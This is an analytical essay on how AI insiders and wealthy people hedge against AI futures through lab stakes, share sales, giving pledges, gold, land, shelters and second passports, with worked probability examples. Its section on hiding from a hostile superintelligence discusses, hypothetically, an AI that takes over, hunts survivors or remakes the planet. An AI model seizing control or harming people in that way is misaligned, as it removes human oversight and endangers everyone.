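No prominent insider seems to have said publicly that they hold a lab stake in case their own labour loses its value. Donors and theorists such as Hillebrandt discuss hedging most explicitly, but they recommend a strategy without saying what they own. Jaan Tallinn has both invested in Anthropic and funded AI safety work, which is consistent with mission hedging but doesn't establish that hedging was his motive.

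The clearest big bet on fast AI progress is Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became famous for his 2024 essays of the same name. Whatever he learned inside OpenAI is now more than two years old, though his fund holds a large stake in Anthropic.

Aschenbrenner's latest letter to investors, which BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) summarises from a Wall Street Journal report, makes a case for profit rather than insurance. He calls the current opportunities "the highest potential return we have seen in the lifetime of the fund" and expects the leading labs' annualised revenue to exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He says he might trim the Anthropic holding as he would any other, but that he would make it the fund's largest position even if he were starting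 afresh.

The fund's recent history also shows why a bet on AI can be poor insurance even when the underlying forecast is sound. From January to the end of September it gained 88.5% after fees, despite losing 65% in the last three months. Money invested in January must therefore have grown more than fivefold by the end of June. In July, AI shares dropped suddenly. The fund had borrowed heavily, its banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell a large part of its public shares to Citadel, a rival firm. Its assets fell from a peak of about $45 billion to about $10 billion.

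Anyone relying on those shares to replace a lost salary in 2030 would have lost much of their insurance in a few bad days in 2026. The broad American market stayed near record levels throughout, and nothing had happened to refute Aschenbrenner's view of AI.

In one respect his portfolio did resemble a displacement hedge. At the end of March the fund was invested in companies that supply computing power and electricity for AI, and was betting against software makers such as Adobe. That combination would make money if AI destroyed much of the software business, which is when a laid-off programmer would need it. But an investor with the same forecast and no fear of unemployment would choose it too. In the July fall, Adobe's shares rose, so the fund lost money on both its AI investments and its bet against Adobe.

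Aschenbrenner says he has since become more careful, summing up his new approach as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." He means existential risk to the fund. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, he had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options before prices fell again in October. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that he is exploring a return to trading with borrowed money.

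Hauke Hillebrandt suggested in a forum comment that a fund like Aschenbrenner's might do good, especially if its profits went to donations and mission hedging. Aschenbrenner could use the money that way, but he has not presented the fund to investors as a charity's reserve.

Anthropic's managers seem to worry more about employees joining for profit than for insurance. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, for Axios, that chief executive Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. One job applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another admitted anonymously on a workplace forum that they had told the interviewer they wouldn't be happy.

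Someone who held Anthropic shares purely as insurance against AI lowering wages would care whether the other labs kept developing AI. If every lab stopped, the shares would be worthless, but the threat to wages would be gone too. If only Anthropic stopped, the holder would lose the insurance and still face the threat.

### What lab employees did with their shares

Employees of private companies usually have to wait for a tender offer to sell their shares. In a tender offer, chosen investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. In OpenAI's October 2025 offer, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. OpenAI had tripled the limit per person to $30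 million, and about 75 people sold that much.

Those 75 probably wanted to sell more, or at least didn't mind selling as much as they could. But we can infer little about their beliefs from the amount alone, since $30 million would be most of a $35 million stake but only a tenth of a $300 million one. Published accounts give the totals but not the proportion of each stake sold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in court that he owned shares worth roughly $30 billion, so a sale at the limit would have been a thousandth of his holding.

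The 2025 sellers missed a large gain. The proposed deal valued OpenAI at $500 billion when Fortune (2025) reported the plans that August. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that a year later the company bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion. Part of that rise came from new money from investors.

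In February 2026, Anthropic was planning a tender offer of its own at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Nine months later it sold shares to the public for the first time. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, gives the price as $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting promised shares. Existing shareholders could also sell in the offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before listing, states that the company receives nothing from their sales.

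Most employees still can't sell most of what they own. Companies that list usually impose a lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell, so that a flood of shares doesn't sink the price. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported before the listing that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual. The final rules released shares in stages:

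- On the first day of trading, staff, former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to about 315 million shares. An earlier version of the filing, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes, capped this at 10% of the group's locked-up securities.
- Four more batches, each of between 303 million and 353 million shares from a wider group of holders, become available between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027.
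- A batch of 1.7 billion shares follows the company's annual results, and others come later in the year.
- The founders face the longest wait, up to 365 days, although they can sell some of their shares after about 180.

As of December 2026, it isn't known how many Anthropic employees sold shares in the first window, so claims that staff are dumping or keeping their shares are guesses. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares that day, but MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) points out that trading volume doesn't show who was selling.

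Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because sensible employees sell shares even when they have no special view of AI. Financial advisers tell people in any industry not to keep nearly all their wealth in one company, especially their employer. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and traded as low as $73.85 on 25 November, at which point a holding worth $10 million at the opening price was worth about $6.6 million. An employee who believes the shares will probably double may still sell half, because the first few million dollars pay for a house and a secure retirement, while the next few million change much less.

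Sellers can also have opposite forecasts. One may think AI shares are absurdly overpriced, while another may expect a catastrophe within five years and want to enjoy the money first. And someone who sells a lab stake and puts the proceeds into a fund that tracks the American stock market still has a good deal of that money invested in the AI industry.

### Pledges to give the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity. The Associated Press, which Canelakes cites, valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. A month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private price, which valued the founders' whole stake at about $99 billion.

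The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. If they gave everything they pledged, they would still have $28 billion between them at the listing price, or an average of $4 billion each. That remaining fifth is far more than anyone needs to live without wages, so the pledges don't show that the founders have given up protection against displacement.

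The founders wouldn't necessarily lose control either. A company they own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no claim on profits, so their votes and wealth come largely from different shares.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking him in 2022 whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity, and adding that all the founders had done so. He said yes, though he wasn't sure whether the job depended on it. He wrote this from memory four years later, but if he is right, people at Anthropic were promising away most of their shares when the company had about forty staff, before those shares were worth a fortune. That makes it harder to dismiss the founders' pledge as publicity for the listing.

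About half of Anthropic's current staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches each share that longer-serving employees pledge with three of its own, and each share from newer employees with one. A longer-serving employee who gives up $1 million of stock therefore sends $4 million to charity, which is a strong reason to pledge regardless of one's views on AI. TechCrunch put the employees' pledges at about $23 billion, roughly a tenth of the equity that staff reportedly hold. Some of what they pledged will sit in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that are not required to pay out each year.

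These arrangements look a little like a mission hedge, because if the money went to AI safety, there would be more of it when AI was booming. TechCrunch estimated that the promised gifts, excluding the founders', were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. At $83, they would be worth about $136 billion. But many of the recipients are undecided, and employees hold the shares because Anthropic paid them in stock, so any hedge would be accidental. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. The hedge could also fail badly, because a serious accident at the company could wipe out much of the gifts' value when safety researchers most needed the money.

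### Gold and farmland

Altman is the only leading AI insider clearly known to have owned gold. He mentioned it in 2016 in a list of emergency supplies, but didn't say how much he had.

Altman, Zuckerberg and Thiel all own plenty of land, but they seem to want it more for homes and retreats than for farm income. Someone who feared displacement might instead buy farmland to collect rent from something AI can't manufacture, and wouldn't need to visit it or live nearby. There is no good public evidence that any of these men bought land for that reason.

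That absence proves little, because hard assets are easy to own quietly. In the United States, large fund managers must publish many of their shareholdings every quarter, and company directors must report trades in their own company's stock, but nobody has to report gold bars kept in a safe. Land registers are public in many places, but the registered owner is often a company with an uninformative name. An insider could have moved a tenth of their fortune into gold and farmland without any journalist noticing.

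A rising gold price doesn't show who is buying gold or whether they are insuring against AI. Central banks buy it to diversify their reserves, jewellers buy it to make jewellery, and savers buy it when they expect inflation or war. Even if the price rose at the same time as bad news about AI companies, the buyers could be investors leaving AI shares that they think are overpriced. Those investors are worried that AI will disappoint, which is nearly the opposite of worrying that it will upend society.

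## In which AI futures would each hedge pay off?

Gold in a safe, a ranch with its own well and AI shares would each help their owner in some of the four futures and do almost nothing in others. The table grades five hedges against investing the same money in an ordinary mix of shares and bonds. The grades are judgements, and some depend heavily on how long the trouble lasts.

| Hedge | Disruption | Displacement | Extinction or takeover | No transformation |
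| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shelter with supplies | Strong for weeks or months, doubtful after about a year | Almost no use | No use against an AI set on killing everyone | Most of the money is gone |
| Remote land | Useful if the owner can get there and the land can feed people | Could gain or lose value | Almost no use | Keeps much of its value as ordinary property |
| Second citizenship | Useful if things are worse at home and the owner leaves in time | Some use, as a choice of tax and welfare systems | No use | Convenient for travel |
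| Gold | Some use, mostly once trade resumes | Preserves savings but earns no share of AI profits | No use | An ordinary investment that pays no income |
| Lab stake | Poor, especially if people blame AI | The best of the five, if the holder can collect | No use | Could do well or lose most of its value |

### Reaching a shelter and living in it

A shelter protects only an owner who reaches it, and some AI-assisted disasters would give much more notice than others. A pandemic might allow weeks, but a cyberattack on the grid could begin with no warning, and the owner would then need a fuelled aircraft, a usable runway and a pilot willing to leave home. Someone who visits a retreat only at weekends has about a two-in-seven chance of being there when a sudden blackout starts. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) raises a similar worry that people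 might not reach US government bunkers before nuclear missiles landed.

To solve this problem, *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) recommends that people live all the time in refuges meant to preserve humanity, because nobody can predict when a catastrophe will come. It also recommends secrecy, self-sufficiency in food and, ideally, complete isolation from the Earth's surface. Few rich people would live like that for decades. An underground refuge also has to get rid of the heat from its occupants and machines, or it becomes too hot to live in.

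Food is less of a problem in a short emergency. According to Beckstead, Switzerland's communal bunkers hold four and a half months of food, and government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's worth. Either is more than enough for a six-week power cut. But an owner who needs guards also has to feed them and probably their families.

The best-known account of the guard problem comes from the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (2022), he describes travelling to a desert resort to give a talk, where his audience turned out to be five very rich men from technology investing and hedge funds. One, who ran a brokerage house and had nearly finished an underground bunker, asked how he could maintain authority over his security force "after the event". The group spent the rest of the hour on this question, considering food stores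 with combination locks that only they could open, disciplinary collars for the guards, and robots to replace the guards. Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards as friends now, and reports that the men rolled their eyes.

One of the men had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound on his signal. If each brought a partner and two children, the compound would have 48 extra people, and a year's food for a family of four would last four weeks.

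The story has only one witness, Rushkoff, who names none of the men and wrote a book about their outlook. His earlier version includes the locks and the collars but not the Seals. Nothing in either version suggests that the men built AI. But their question is a good one whether or not the meeting went exactly as described. In a six-week outage, the guards would expect banks and courts to return, so they would still value a promise of wages and could expect to be punished for a mutiny. In a collapse with no end in sight, the owner would have little to offer except the food, which the guards could take. Replacing the guards with robots might not solve this, since hackers or a hostile AI could turn the robots against their owner.

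Shelters also get harder to maintain over time. Rushkoff points out that a conventional indoor farm can replace contaminated soil or a failed crop, while people in a sealed bunker can't get replacements from outside. Private islands need deliveries of staples, and their solar panels and water filters need regular servicing. So a shelter is best suited to a crisis that lasts long enough to empty the shops but ends before equipment such as water filters wears out.

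Beckstead finds that refuges would do little to help humanity recover from many catastrophes, because plenty of farmers, hunters and isolated communities would survive as well. But a private owner may care only whether their own family gets through safely, so a bunker could be worth having during a year of riots even if it made no difference to the future of civilisation.

Under displacement, a shelter mostly costs its owner money because it needs upkeep and produces no income. It becomes useful if displaced people start rioting, but only because displacement has then led to disruption.

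### Remote land and a second passport

Remote land has an advantage over a city flat in a breakdown, because cities depend on constant deliveries of food. Whether a distant country is safer than a distant part of one's own depends on the disaster. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on how different places might withstand global catastrophes. They didn't assess AI as a separate danger, but they did cover pandemics, large cyberattacks and nuclear war, all of which AI could help cause. They found no country that is resilient to every catastrophe. Australia came up most often as a promising place, which they attribute partly to a small group of researchers who concentrate on Australia and New Zealand.

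Isolation helps most in a pandemic. During Covid-19, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. Longer border closures were associated with fewer Covid deaths on islands but not in other places. But in a long infrastructure failure, isolation puts people far from help and from suppliers of fuel and medicine. A house in New Zealand is therefore a better hedge against an engineered virus than against a cyberattack that stops world trade.

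Boyd and Wilson's *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (2022) rates New Zealand among the five island nations most resilient to a catastrophe that blocks sunlight. In The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023), Wilson says New Zealanders would have enough to eat even if crops fell by 61%. But the country no longer refines fuel, and its farms rely on imported diesel, pesticides and machinery. Boyd and Wilson warn that failures in these supply systems could cause rapid social breakdown.

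*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that, at current production levels, frost-resistant crops could not feed New Zealand's whole population after a nuclear war. This may be compatible with the more encouraging finding, since the country also gets a lot of food from grazing animals, and the paper mentions livestock fed on frost-resistant grass as one remedy. An owner with a private well and a tank of diesel would still have neighbors without water or fuel.

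A remote refuge also has to be easy for its owner to reach but hard for everyone else. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, would prefer an island that aeroplanes can't reach, because air passengers bring disease. Such an island wouldn't suit most rich people, who plan to fly in. JC Cole, a security-minded farmer whom Rushkoff visited, instead set up refuges within three hours' drive of New York. That gives his investors a better chance of arriving, but it also puts the refuges within reach of millions of hungry people.

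Closing the border is a large part of what makes an island safe in a pandemic, so the owner of a holiday house there may need a second citizenship or a residence permit to reach it. DW's *New Zealand* (2021) mentions reports that wealthy Americans activated long-held plans to move there when the coronavirus hit. It also covers the residency of Google's co-founder Larry Page, under a scheme that required an investment of 10 million New Zealand dollars (about $6.9 million) over three years. Page's reasons may have had nothing to do with catastrophe.

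The journalist Matt Nippert, who investigated Peter Thiel's New Zealand citizenship, told DW that the country is a "legal bunker", with honest officials and few guns. He suspected that Thiel wanted a fallback in case the American tax authorities came after him. That would make a passport mildly useful under displacement, when governments might raise taxes on the owners of AI. Escaping those taxes wouldn't be simple, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. A person with no AI wealth might do better with a passport from a country that shares its AI profits with its citizens than with one from New Zealand, which has no leading AI company to tax.

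### Hiding from a hostile superintelligence

Shelters let people outlast a danger or escape its notice. Neither would probably work against a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, because it could search for survivors and would not die out as an epidemic does. Beckstead puts runaway AI in the same "overkill" category as an alien invasion, because a force that powerful could probably destroy anyone left in a refuge easily.

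Sam Altman made the same point at the Wall Street Journal conference in October 2023 where he mentioned his "structures". Business Insider reports that he was asked whether developments in AI worried him enough to have a bunker ready. He answered, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong," and called the question ridiculous. Earlier that year he had taken the danger seriously enough to endorse a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

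A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the argument further. A billionaire can wait out an asteroid strike in a bunker, but an AI that has remade the planet for its own purposes may leave nowhere habitable to return to. A. Nobody also argues that an AI would hunt down every last person, since even one survivor would pose some risk. This second claim is weaker because it assumes that the AI would use whatever resources it took to remove a tiny risk, while an AI with other goals might find better uses for them.

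Turchin and Green suggest that finding and killing small groups in remote places might take a hostile AI more effort than it was worth, at least for a while. This offers more hope to obscure islanders than to a famous technologist whose building plans are on file with the local authority. The argument also fails if the AI destroys the conditions people need to live instead of hunting them.

Many AI disasters wouldn't involve a superintelligence that wants people dead, and a remote refuge could protect against some of them. Turchin and Green imagine an army of military drones that receives a bad command or catches a computer virus and attacks people indiscriminately. People on an island without robots could survive until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel or ammunition. If a terrorist used AI to design a biological virus, a remote house would protect against it as it would against any other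 virus. The executives who rehearsed for "the day after" mostly had a cyberattack in mind, which would also be survivable.

This reply holds for disruption, but it doesn't show that shelters are a hedge against extinction. Takeover is less clear-cut, because humanity could permanently lose control but survive. A remote house might then be comfortable, but its owner would keep it only as long as the AI allowed. Gold, shares and passports are likewise valuable only while someone with power honours them or wants to trade.

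### What a lab stake needs in order to pay

Shares in an AI company could pay enormously under displacement, but only if the company is one of the winners, its shareholders can still enforce their claims, and the state does not take most of the gains.

As an invented example, suppose a $1 million stake in a lab would grow to $10 million if that lab were among the winners. Suppose this has a 40% chance of happening, shareholders would then have an 80% chance of being able to collect, and a tax would take half the gain. The holder then has a 32% chance of ending up with $5.5 million. If the stake is otherwise worthless, its average value is $1.76 million. Someone could therefore predict displacement correctly and still be uninsured about two times in three. Spreading the money across several labs would improve the chance of holding a winner but not the chance of collecting, because a breakdown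 in property rights would probably hit every lab's shareholders at once.

Picking the winner is hard even for industry insiders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June but warned that the lead might not last. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes better AI.

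Axios also thought it unlikely that one company would take the whole market. That makes it easier to own one of the surviving companies but may reduce what each is worth. If five labs sell equally good AI accountants, competition could push the price towards the cost of electricity and chips. Customers would then get most of the benefit, and the best hedge against displacement might be shares in a power company.

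A company's own rules can also limit the payout. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the returns of investors and employees, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, but they would have lost any gains beyond that in the most extreme version of displacement. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes Altman's 2025 explanation for dropping the cap, that it "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". OpenAI's *Our structure* dates the reorganisation that followed to October 2025. Since then, OpenAI shares have been a better hedge against displacement because their returns are no longer capped.

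Before that reorganisation, OpenAI's for-profit company advised investors in its operating agreement to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure "what role money will play" once AGI exists. Companies routinely warn investors that they could lose all their money, but OpenAI also warned that money itself might stop mattering in the usual way.

The warning is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed, because lawyers write such passages to protect companies from lawsuits, and investors put in billions of dollars anyway. But it describes a real problem with the hedge. If AI made everything plentiful and everyone had access to it, shareholders would hardly need the money they collected. If whoever controlled AI decided who got what, shareholders might have valid claims they couldn't enforce. A lab stake is most valuable between these extremes, where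 AI does most of the work but people still have to buy what they want.

Lab shares would be a poor hedge against disruption. Stock exchanges might close, and shareholders might be unable to exchange their holdings for food. If AI had helped cause the disaster, governments might also break up the labs or halt their work. A war could instead raise demand for military AI, but a government that badly needed a lab's technology might take over the lab. American law would entitle the shareholders to compensation, but the amount might exclude the future profits they were counting on.

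### Would capital and land keep their value?

Since late 2024, economists and AI writers have argued about whether wealth will matter more or less once AI can do most work. The blogger L Rudolf L took the first view in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, published in December 2024. Today, even a very rich person has to find, persuade and manage talented people. If AI could do their work, money would buy results directly, and people without money would lose the bargaining power that their labour gives them.

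Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, made a related case a year later in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. So far, machines have tended to raise wages by making workers more productive. If machines could replace workers entirely, nearly all income would go to whoever owned the machines, and people who started with more and saved more would pull further ahead. Trammell and Patel concluded that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

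Such a tax would reduce the payout from a lab stake, but it would probably also reduce the need for one. If governments used the revenue to give everyone a good income, a displaced translator who owned shares would lose part of the gain on them but receive a payment that made the loss bearable. Shareholders have more to fear from a small group that seizes the gains and shares nothing.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge challenges the idea that ownership will protect anyone for long. He compares human investors to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost their dominance to the people who ran the new economy. If AI systems make all the important decisions, human shareholders could become owners in name only who don't understand what they own. This is plausible over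 several decades, but it is less of a worry for someone who needs a stake in an AI lab to replace ten years of lost wages.

Land seems worth owning if machines can make almost everything else, though the land that AI makes scarce may not be where someone has bought a retreat. Data centres need power lines and cooling, and people with more free time may compete for pleasant places near their friends. Beautiful coastline could become more valuable as AI's owners got richer. Ordinary farmland might lose value if AI made it possible to grow more food on fewer acres. Land is also easy to tax because nobody can hide it or move it abroad, and an owner without wages would need another way to pay the tax each year.

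Gold avoids some of these problems because its owner can move it and it doesn't depend on any company's success. In the first weeks of a breakdown, neighbours would probably rather have fuel or antibiotics. Gold would be more useful later, when people are trading again but don't trust the banks. Under displacement, it might preserve the existing wealth of an owner who loses their job to AI, but it would give them no share of AI's profits.

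### If AI never transforms the economy

The five hedges leave their owners with very different amounts of money if the feared future never arrives. According to Rushkoff, one Texas builder's shelters ranged from $40,000 for an 8-by-12-foot room to $8.3 million for a model with a pool and a bowling lane. Few people want a second-hand bunker, so the owner would lose most of that money. For someone with $1 billion, though, even the most expensive model costs less than 1% of their wealth.

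Remote land is easier to justify, because the owner can enjoy it and later sell it. Gold may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI. A lab stake could still do well, but investors have already priced in a lot of growth, and AI that is merely useful might not justify today's share prices.

### Which fear explains which purchase

A shelter, if it is a hedge against AI at all, suggests that its owner fears disruption, while a stake in an AI lab held as insurance suggests that its owner expects displacement. One person can sensibly hold both, since one could follow the other.

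Neither purchase shows how likely the owner thinks extinction is, because neither would help if it happened. Someone who thought AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of causing a survivable war would have good reason to build a bunker, but only because of the possible war. Similarly, in 2023 Altman could keep his reinforced basements for other emergencies without contradicting his belief that they would be useless if AGI went wrong.

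## How much does a hedge reveal about what its owner expects?

A rich person's bunker reveals very little about how likely its owner thinks a disaster is. A billionaire could sensibly buy one even if they thought the chance of disaster was less than 1%. The title of Isegoria's blog post about Silicon Valley's preppers gives the reason: *A Remote Event, but One with a Very Severe Downside*.

### The lowest probability that justifies a shelter

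Whether a shelter is worth buying depends on the probability of disaster and on four other quantities:

- *c* is the cost, minus whatever the owner could get by selling the shelter later.
- *a* is the money value of the owner's everyday enjoyment of the property.
- *B* is the loss the owner would suffer in the disaster without a shelter, also valued in money. It includes the danger of dying as well as lost property.
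- *q* is the share of that loss that the shelter removes.

Let *p* be the probability that the disaster happens while the owner has the shelter. On average the shelter then prevents a loss of *p* × *q* × *B*, and the owner gets *a* whether or not anything happens. Buying makes sense if *a* + *pqB* is at least *c*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold probability:

*p*\* = (*c* − *a*) / (*qB*)

Here are two invented buyers.

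| | Billionaire | Saver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wealth | $10 billion | $500,000 |
| Cost of the shelter (*c*) | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Everyday enjoyment (*a*) | $0 | $0 |
| Loss in a disaster (*B*) | $5 billion | $250,000 |
| Share of the loss removed (*q*) | 30% | 30% |
| Threshold probability (*p*\*) | 0.67% | 67% |

Both buyers value the loss at half their wealth, and the shelters work equally well. The thresholds differ by a factor of 100 because the billionaire spends a thousandth of their wealth and the saver spends a tenth. If the billionaire keeps the shelter for 20 years, the billionaire's 0.67% threshold equals about a 1 in 3,000 chance of disaster per year.

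The saver's threshold may be too high, because $250,000 is a low value to put on avoiding something that could kill one's family. The extra pay that people demand for dangerous work implies that they value their own lives at millions of dollars. If the saver set *B* at $5 million, the threshold would fall to 3.3%, which is still five times the billionaire's.

Everyday enjoyment can make a purchase even less informative. Suppose the billionaire's $10 million buys a ranch with a shelter, and they would have paid $9.5 million for the ranch alone. The threshold drops to 0.03%. If they would have paid the full $10 million for the ranch alone, it drops to zero. Comfort counts as enjoyment too. Isegoria quotes Reid Hoffman's description of a hideaway as a "safety blanket", which gives a nervous owner some comfort even when nothing goes wrong.

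The probability in the formula covers every danger the shelter guards against. Suppose the billionaire thinks there is a 0.3% chance of nuclear war, a 0.3% chance of a terrible pandemic, a 0.1% chance of prolonged riots and no chance of an AI disaster. If the shelter would help equally in each case, the total of 0.7% is enough to justify buying it.

Real preppers seem to worry about several things at once. According to RTÉ's *The ultra rich are spending big to prepare for a major disaster*, the five rich men who questioned Douglas Rushkoff about their bunkers wanted to know whether climate change was a bigger risk than biological warfare. In a list of preparations from around 2017, the business news site Quartz reported that the venture capitalist Marvin Liao bought weapons and took archery classes. Steve Huffman, who runs Reddit, had laser eye surgery because glasses might be hard to find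 after a collapse, and good eyesight would be useful whatever caused it.

The threshold is also only a minimum. A billionaire would buy the shelter whether they put the danger at 1% or 90%, and someone who buys out of dread may never have thought about the probability.

If a shelter would hardly help, no probability is high enough to justify it. Suppose it would remove only 0.1% of the billionaire's loss in an AI takeover. The threshold would then be 200%, which is impossible. So people can sincerely believe that AI may well kill everyone and still own no bunker. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The fact that he has no known shelter doesn't show that he is insincere.

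### From a purchase to a belief

An outsider who learns about a shelter can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much more likely it is that the owner expects an AI disaster. The rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds, so that a 20% chance becomes 1 to 4. The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

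The table below considers 1,000 hypothetical insiders, of whom 200 expect an AI disaster. The first column uses ownership of any kind of shelter as evidence. The second uses a precaution that would make little sense against any other disaster, such as keeping a refuge free of networked machines that an AI could take over. All the inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

| | Any shelter | AI-specific hedge |
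| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners among the 200 who expect an AI disaster | 120 (60%) | 40 (20%) |
| Owners among the 800 who do not | 400 (50%) | 32 (4%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 5 |
| Chance that an owner expects an AI disaster | 120 out of 520, or 23% | 40 out of 72, or 56% |

Learning that someone has an ordinary shelter raises the chance that they are afraid only from 20% to 23%. Learning that they have the AI-specific hedge raises it to 56%, even though few people have one, whether or not they are afraid. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the ownership rates of people who are afraid and people who aren't, not on how common the purchase is among those who are afraid.

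The low threshold for billionaires is one reason to expect a ratio close to 1 for ordinary shelters. If almost any rich person can justify a bunker by pointing to nuclear war and pandemics, those who also fear AI won't be much more likely to own one.

Failing to find a hedge is also weak evidence. In the example, 160 of the 928 insiders with no AI-specific hedge (17%) expect a disaster. An outsider who searched an insider's affairs thoroughly and found no such hedge should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the insider expects a disaster only from 20% to 17%.

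The 56% is the chance that the owner *expects* a disaster, not the chance that one will happen. The chance of a disaster also depends on how good insiders' judgement is, and studies of insiders in other fields offer some evidence about that.

### What weakens the inference

Many of the famous purchases, including Thiel's citizenship and Altman's stockpile, are too old to reflect anything AI labs have learned recently. The people on Quartz's list were also preparing several years before ChatGPT. Earlier generations prepared for other disasters, and Quartz notes that President Kennedy encouraged Americans to build bomb shelters during the Cold War.

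An owner who already has a shelter can also become more worried without buying another one, so the new fear may not be visible. The owner would reveal more by suddenly stocking the shelter with food after ignoring it for ten years, or by moving the children to a nearby school.

Rich people also copy one another. Longreads (2017) quotes a New Yorker investigation from that year, in which Tim Chang, a managing director at the venture-capital firm Mayfield Fund, described "financial-hacking dinners" where people in Silicon Valley discuss their backup plans. Someone who starts looking for property after such a dinner may have learned nothing new about the danger.

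Imitation makes it easy to overcount evidence. Suppose ten people at one lab own shelters, and an outsider wants to know whether the lab's staff have seen something alarming. The outsider puts the chance at 20% beforehand and gives each shelter a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the ten decided independently, the combined ratio is 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, and the chance rises to 61%. If nine of them copied the first, it rises only to 23%, even though newspapers would report ten shelters in both cases.

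Nobody knows the real rates for the Bayesian example. Hoffman guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had a hideaway, but he didn't separate those who expected an AI disaster from those who didn't, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from his guess. The ratio could even be below 1, because people who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to build a shelter, while people who think AI is harmless may still want one in case of nuclear war. If 50% of the people who expected an AI disaster owned shelters and 60% of everyone else did, learning that somebody owned one would lower the chance that they expected an AI disaster from 20% to 17%.

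An anonymous survey asking AI staff both what they expect and what they own could provide the ratio, although some of the most secretive owners would refuse to answer.

Press coverage makes the missing rates harder to notice. Harrison Dupré lists several hedgers and writes that many of them are "putting their money where their mouths very often are", but the main example is Altman's 2016 stockpile. Magazines don't profile AI executives for having made no unusual preparations. If 30 out of 1,000 insiders had bunkers and reporters found ten, the public would read about those ten for years and not hear about the 970 without one.

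### Secret hedges and public ones

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an expensive action can show what a mere claim can't. His main example was education. Employers can't see directly who is able, and every applicant claims to be. Suppose a degree costs an able student $30,000 in fees and effort but a less able student $70,000, because the work is harder. If employers pay graduates $50,000 more over a career, only able students will enrol, and the degree identifies them even if they learned nothing useful. If employers pay $80,000 more, both kinds will enrol and the degree will no longer distinguish them, which economists call pooling.

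Unlike a degree, a shelter costs everyone the same, but its benefit depends on what the buyer expects. A buyer who expects a disaster values the protection highly, while one who doesn't may still get a pleasant house, some status among friends and perhaps publicity. Buying a shelter distinguishes these two people only if the price is higher than its other benefits are worth.

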